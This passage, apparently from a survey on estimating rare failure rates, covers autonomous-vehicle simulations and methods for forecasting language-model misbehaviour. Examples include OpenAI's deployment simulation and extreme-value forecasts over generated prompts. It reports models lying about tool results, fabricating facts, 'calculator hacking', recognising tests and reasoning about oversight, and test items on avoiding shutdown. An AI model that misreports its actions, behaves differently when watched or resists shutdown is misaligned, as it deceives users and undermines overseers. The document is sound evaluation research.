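| Threshold | Typical sampling, 1.3 million runs | Typical sampling, 100,000 runs | Search, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
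| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

O'Kelly and colleagues report that the search reduced the variance by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold. The standard errors in the table imply smaller reductions, by factors of 2.5 and 4.4 for the two rarest events and 1.5 for the next rarest, and no reduction for the most common.

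These comparisons leave out the 100 rounds of 5,000 runs used to learn the search distribution. If the researchers had used all 600,000 runs for typical sampling, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the search. However, they used this car to tune the method. For a second car, which drove mainly by camera, they needed only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs. At the rarest threshold, 50,000 further runs then gave a standard error of 18 per million, compared with 46 for 50,000 typical runs, so the search was more precise even counting the runs used for learning.

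The search also gave lower estimates than typical sampling in seven of the eight comparisons across the two cars, using the longer typical run where there was one. At the 0.19-second threshold, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors. This is not strong evidence of a fault, because results at neighbouring thresholds come from the same runs, but it is consistent with the search having missed some of the dangerous situations.

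*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. Torc Robotics, which employs three of the researchers, supported the work. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs with errors drawn from the assumed distribution.

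The researchers then tried two searches. One used reinforcement learning to choose errors that would cause a collision, and succeeded in 94.6% of 300 runs. The other used a diffusion model, a type of generative network, and produced nine collisions in 300 runs. Judging by the average log-probabilities, the errors in the diffusion-model collisions were more likely than those in the reinforcement-learning collisions by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Warner and colleagues found that avoiding four of the nine diffusion-model collisions would have required harder braking than the truck was capable of, and attributed the other five to the planner. An engineer who wants the planner's own failure rate would count only those five.

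Warner and colleagues did not reweight the collisions, so neither 94.6% nor nine in 300 is a failure rate. The 2,000 runs without a collision limit the rate to about 0.15% with 95% confidence, but only for this scenario and this distribution of errors. The researchers chose that distribution as an upper limit on the errors a safety requirement would allow, and did not measure it on real sensors. Even a correctly reweighted rate would therefore describe a truck whose sensors only just met the requirement.

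## Language models: logged conversations and constructed prompts

A brake controller's inputs are numbers, so an analyst can set limits for each one and spread samples evenly between those limits. A language model instead receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens have identification numbers, but tokens 500 and 501 may have nothing in common, so limits on those numbers would select an arbitrary set of strings.

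The analyst could still fix a length and make every string of that length equally likely. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 3 × 10¹¹⁷ strings of 25 tokens. Nearly all of them are meaningless. Even if 1,000 different tokens would make sense at every position, a uniformly drawn string would make sense with probability (1,000/50,257)²⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. Allowing shorter strings would hardly help, because strings of the full length outnumber all shorter ones by about 50,000 to one.

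### Counting every string once

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*, weight all strings equally anyway. They justify this with a version of the principle of indifference. Direct uniform draws would be useless, so their method, OmniInput, obtains the same statistics indirectly:

1. Start with a random string and keep changing its tokens at random, favouring changes that make the model rate the string as more probable. This is a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the current state.
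2. Correct for the fact that the chain visits probable strings too often. The size of this bias is known, so importance weights can remove it.
3. Sort the strings by *z*, the average negative log probability that the model gives to their tokens, and estimate the relative number of strings ρ(*z*) in each narrow range of *z*.
4. Ask people to score about 30 strings from each range between 0 and 1, according to how understandable they are. Call the average score *r*(*z*).
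5. Calculate the precision for all strings up to some limit on *z*, which is Σ *r*(*z*)ρ(*z*) / Σ ρ(*z*).

ρ is the pushforward of the uniform distribution over strings, up to a constant factor. To check the estimates, Liu and colleagues trained a tiny model on strings of eight digits whose sum is divisible by 30. They could run this model on all 100 million possible strings, and the sampled estimates were very close to the true values.

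They then applied the method to two sizes of GPT-2 and to Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2. The strings GPT-2 rated most probable mostly repeated the same words, so they restricted the scoring to a middle range. In that range, most of the 25-token strings from both GPT-2 models were understandable, but few of the 100-token strings were. They used different ranges of *z* for the two lengths (2 to 4 and 4 to 5), so length may not be the only reason for the difference. Llama 1 did better than Llama 2 in the range they chose.

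These scores depend heavily on the choice of range. Liu and colleagues point out that when ρ differs greatly between values of *z*, the overall precision is roughly the precision at the value with the most strings. Improbable strings are far more numerous than probable ones, so the result mostly describes strings near the upper limit of the range.

A sentiment classifier was 91% accurate on its usual test data, but the strings it rated as positive were often ungrammatical collections of words with positive associations. This suggests that the classifier relies on keywords more than on sentence structure. Ordinary reviews would rarely expose this, because their positive words usually appear in positive sentences.

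In a later paper, *Model-diff*, the same group (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) abandoned the full set of strings. They write that most token sequences are random and of no benefit for analysis, so they keep only the strings to which a model gives a low *z* and weight those equally. As in VeriFlow, the model's learned distribution of typical inputs defines the region, and sampling is uniform within it. To compare two models, they take strings that are plausible under one and count how many are more or less plausible under the other. The comparison detected distinctive patterns in a model after they added noise to its weights, which might help a developer recognise a disguised copy.

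Another compromise is to draw each token independently from some distribution, which need not be uniform. Wu and Hilton (2024) do this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* because one of their estimation methods requires it and another becomes much easier to run. Like TREPAN's original rule for numerical inputs, independent sampling ignores the relations between the parts of an input, which carry most of the meaning in text. Wu and Hilton suggest that future work could use the output of a separate generative model as the input distribution.

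### Prompts spread over chosen categories

People who test language models usually get varied prompts by listing topics, situations or kinds of user and writing prompts for each, often with the help of another language model. For example, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before any user arrives. The prompts told a model to assist in various domains, such as sales or medicine, and to adopt various personalities. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one of two actions was misaligned, such as avoiding a change that would temporarily shut the model down.

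Developers also automate the testing. In 2025, Anthropic was preparing to release an evaluation agent from its work on automated alignment auditing, along with other test materials, for other developers and third parties to use.

A set of constructed prompts can cover situations that users have not yet tried, which is also the main advantage of uniform sampling. But the prompts can be spread evenly only over categories the designer chooses, so the measured rate of misbehavior depends on those categories. Suppose a model misbehaves on 30% of medical prompts and on no others. A test with ten equally represented topics, one of them medicine, gives an overall rate of 3%. If the designer divides medicine into ten specialties and leaves the other nine topics whole, medicine makes up 10 of 19 topics and the rate rises to 16%. If 1% of real conversations are medical and resemble the test prompts,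 the rate in use is 0.3%.

A set with equal numbers of prompts per category can still be uneven within each category. A language model asked for thousands of medical prompts will produce some ailments and some ways of asking more often than others, so the set also reflects that model's biases.

### Replaying logged conversations

To estimate how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use, a developer can start from what users have already written. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI. The procedure, deployment simulation, works as follows:

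1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it. The part that remains is the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Use another language model, with a fixed set of grading instructions, to count how many replies show each known misbehaviour. The share is the forecast.
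5. If the company releases the model, apply the same grading to its real conversations and compare.

Williams and colleagues replay logged conversations with a different system in place of the original, stopping after one reply per prefix. In preliminary experiments, they saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

Sampling the logs "uniformly" means only that every record has the same chance of selection, as with background records for Shapley values. The result is a typical-input sample. If 40% of logged messages ask for help with writing, about 40% of the sample will too.

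Sampling individual messages from the logs gives a conversation with 50 user messages 50 times the weight of a conversation with one. The resulting failure rates are therefore per reply, and do not directly give the share of conversations or users affected by a failure.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, from four models in the GPT-5 series that reason before answering. About 700,000 were from the newest, GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 from each of the others. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine are mostly deception or poor conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

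### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One covers nine of the harmful-content categories and uses what OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumes that each misbehaviour will occur at the same rate as in the previous model.

The first comparison between the simulation and the difficult prompts tested how well each predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the 27 cases (nine categories in each of three releases). Of these 13, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%).

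That gap partly reflects a single category. Three of the six errors for the difficult prompts were on extremism, where the prompts produced no violations from any of the models and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. A developer also cannot know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, and over all 27 cases the simulation had a smaller advantage, with 20 right (74%) against 16 (59%) for the difficult prompts.

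Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

This kind of correlation tends to be high for any method that can distinguish common misbehaviours from rare ones, because the rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000 replies. In a rough check using the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the logarithms of the forecast and real rates have a correlation of about 0.88. Using the previous model's rates as the forecast, which requires no simulation, gives about 0.87.

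The table shows six of the GPT-5.4 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

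The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools, in which the model misreports or invents the results of a search or other tool. It also predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, but they became more common. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser while behaving as if it had run a search, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

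Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would give better estimates than the previous model's rates, but overall it did not. It scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The scoring rule gives most weight to common misbehaviours and large misses, so the result depended largely on lying about tools, fabricated facts and calculator hacking. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they had changed less. It is more useful for detecting a change than for estimating a rate that has stayed about the same.

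The simulation did better against the difficult prompts, estimating rates more accurately in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). This is weaker evidence than a forecast registered before the release would be. The researchers registered their first predictions on 6 March 2026, improved their software after the release, and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two mistakes, one in the calculations for the difficult prompts and one in a previous rate. Both corrections made the simulation look worse. The researchers report these changes and advise against treating the final result as confirmatory.

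### Old prefixes or an unrealistic environment

A forecast can fail because users write different things to the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real service. Williams and colleagues separated the two with a third set of replies, which GPT-5.4 wrote to prefixes from its own later conversations:

- Comparing these replies with GPT-5.4's real conversations isolates the environment, because the model and the kinds of prefix are the same.
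- Comparing them with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 prefixes isolates the effect of using old inputs.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For this pair of models, an out-of-date typical-input distribution caused less error than an inaccurate imitation of the system around the model. The researchers suspect that the main fault, since fixed, was that they generated replies by a different procedure from ChatGPT's.

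The age of the prefixes still matters, since at least half of the categories varied more within one model's period of use than between consecutive models. Changes to system prompts during those periods complicate this comparison. The researchers drew prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent conversations would have been better.

Tools are a harder problem because a model that edits files or searches the web depends on things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model tried to identify the real session in each pair of real and simulated ones. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% after the simulator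 was given the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only connections. An error rate of 50% would mean that real and simulated sessions were indistinguishable.

OpenAI has continued to use the method for coding agents. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an account by the analyst firm Futurum Group, describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. The inputs are typical of use by OpenAI's own employees, so the comparison may not hold for other users.

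### Models that recognise a test

A language model may recognise an unusual constructed prompt as a test and behave differently because of it, a problem that did not arise with the brake controller. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that did this to fool LIME and SHAP, but a language model can do it without anyone intending it.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether complete sessions came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the sessions in each group of conventional tests as evaluations, apparently because of cues such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations and, according to OpenAI's announcement, 5.1% of simulated ones.

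The researchers also looked for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning. The model reasoned about oversight in 0.12% of real replies, compared with 62% to 76% of replies in two groups of alignment tests. On all three of their measures, simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. These results give a reason to doubt low misbehaviour rates on prompts that look like tests, although they do not show how much recognition changed the model's behaviour.

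### A public substitute for private logs

Outside auditors cannot see OpenAI's logs. The best-known public alternative is WildChat, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their conversations. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, with models much older than the GPT-5 series.

Williams and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each. The estimated misbehavior rates differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private logs. Using the WildChat estimates, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, a little better than chance.

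An outside auditor would usually not see the models' private reasoning either. For the misalignment categories, grading without it raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

WildChat therefore gives a rough idea of how common a misbehaviour is, but it cannot reliably detect small differences between models. It may also work better for OpenAI's models than for others, because all its conversations were with ChatGPT. The test used one reply per conversation, so some of the gap between WildChat and the private logs may come from differences in how the two samples weight long conversations.

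### What logs miss

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million logged conversations. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use adversarial tests and targeted searches for rarer dangers.

A search for unknown misbehaviours needs more than one case of each, and the researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations were enough to detect any new misaligned behaviour that occurred in at least about one reply in 35,000, and the audit found none. In an earlier period, an audit of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but this is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour.

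Logs of past conversations can't include new uses. If a new model can operate other software and its predecessor couldn't, people will ask it for things that nobody asked the predecessor for. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from successive versions of similar models and don't show that the method works after such a change.

Some existing uses are missing from the sample because of how companies handle data. The main study left out people who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve models. It also left out temporary chats, business accounts, software that calls the model directly, and conversations with attached files. The excluded users may differ from the rest. For example, a company that processes contracts through its own software would not appear in the sample, however many requests it made.

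### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Jones and colleagues partly address the problem that harmful replies are rare. A test usually records whether one reply to a prompt was harmful, but models generate replies at random, so a prompt that produced a safe reply may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance, called the elicitation probability, for each test prompt. They then use the highest values to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce a harmful reply.

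Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. It is roughly what one would expect for the worst of *n* prompts. Jones and colleagues argue from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, that for large *n*

log(1/*n*) = −*a* log(−log *Q*(*n*)) + *b*.

They estimate the constants *a* and *b* by fitting a straight line to the ten highest values in the test, then extend the line to larger *n*. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of *Q* by the same fraction. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. The base-10 logarithm has gone from −3 to −2, so the fraction is two-thirds. Applying it again for each further tenfold increase gives 4.6% for the worst in 10,000 prompts, 13% for the worst in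 100,000 and 26% for the worst in a million.

Small chances of a harmful reply can also add up across many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

To test the forecasts, the researchers had a language model generate 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict how likely the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce harmful output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test prompts was too low in 72%. For most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than generating many replies but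 misses other harmful wordings.

The average error with the system prompts for different domains and personalities was 0.05 on the probability scale, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. It rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no test prompt made the misaligned answer more likely than the other answer.

Estimating small elicitation probabilities from repeated replies takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the computation by steering a copy of the model towards harmful replies and correcting the result with importance weights. Their method estimates the probability of rare replies to a given prompt, but the tester still has to choose the prompts.

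Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution, and in their experiments both came from the same generated set. Their method can therefore use a small sample to predict the worst case in a larger sample of the same kind, so a test with constructed prompts predicts only the worst case among more constructed prompts. A forecast for real use would have to start from logged prompts, and it could still fail if people learned from the model's refusals and changed how they asked.
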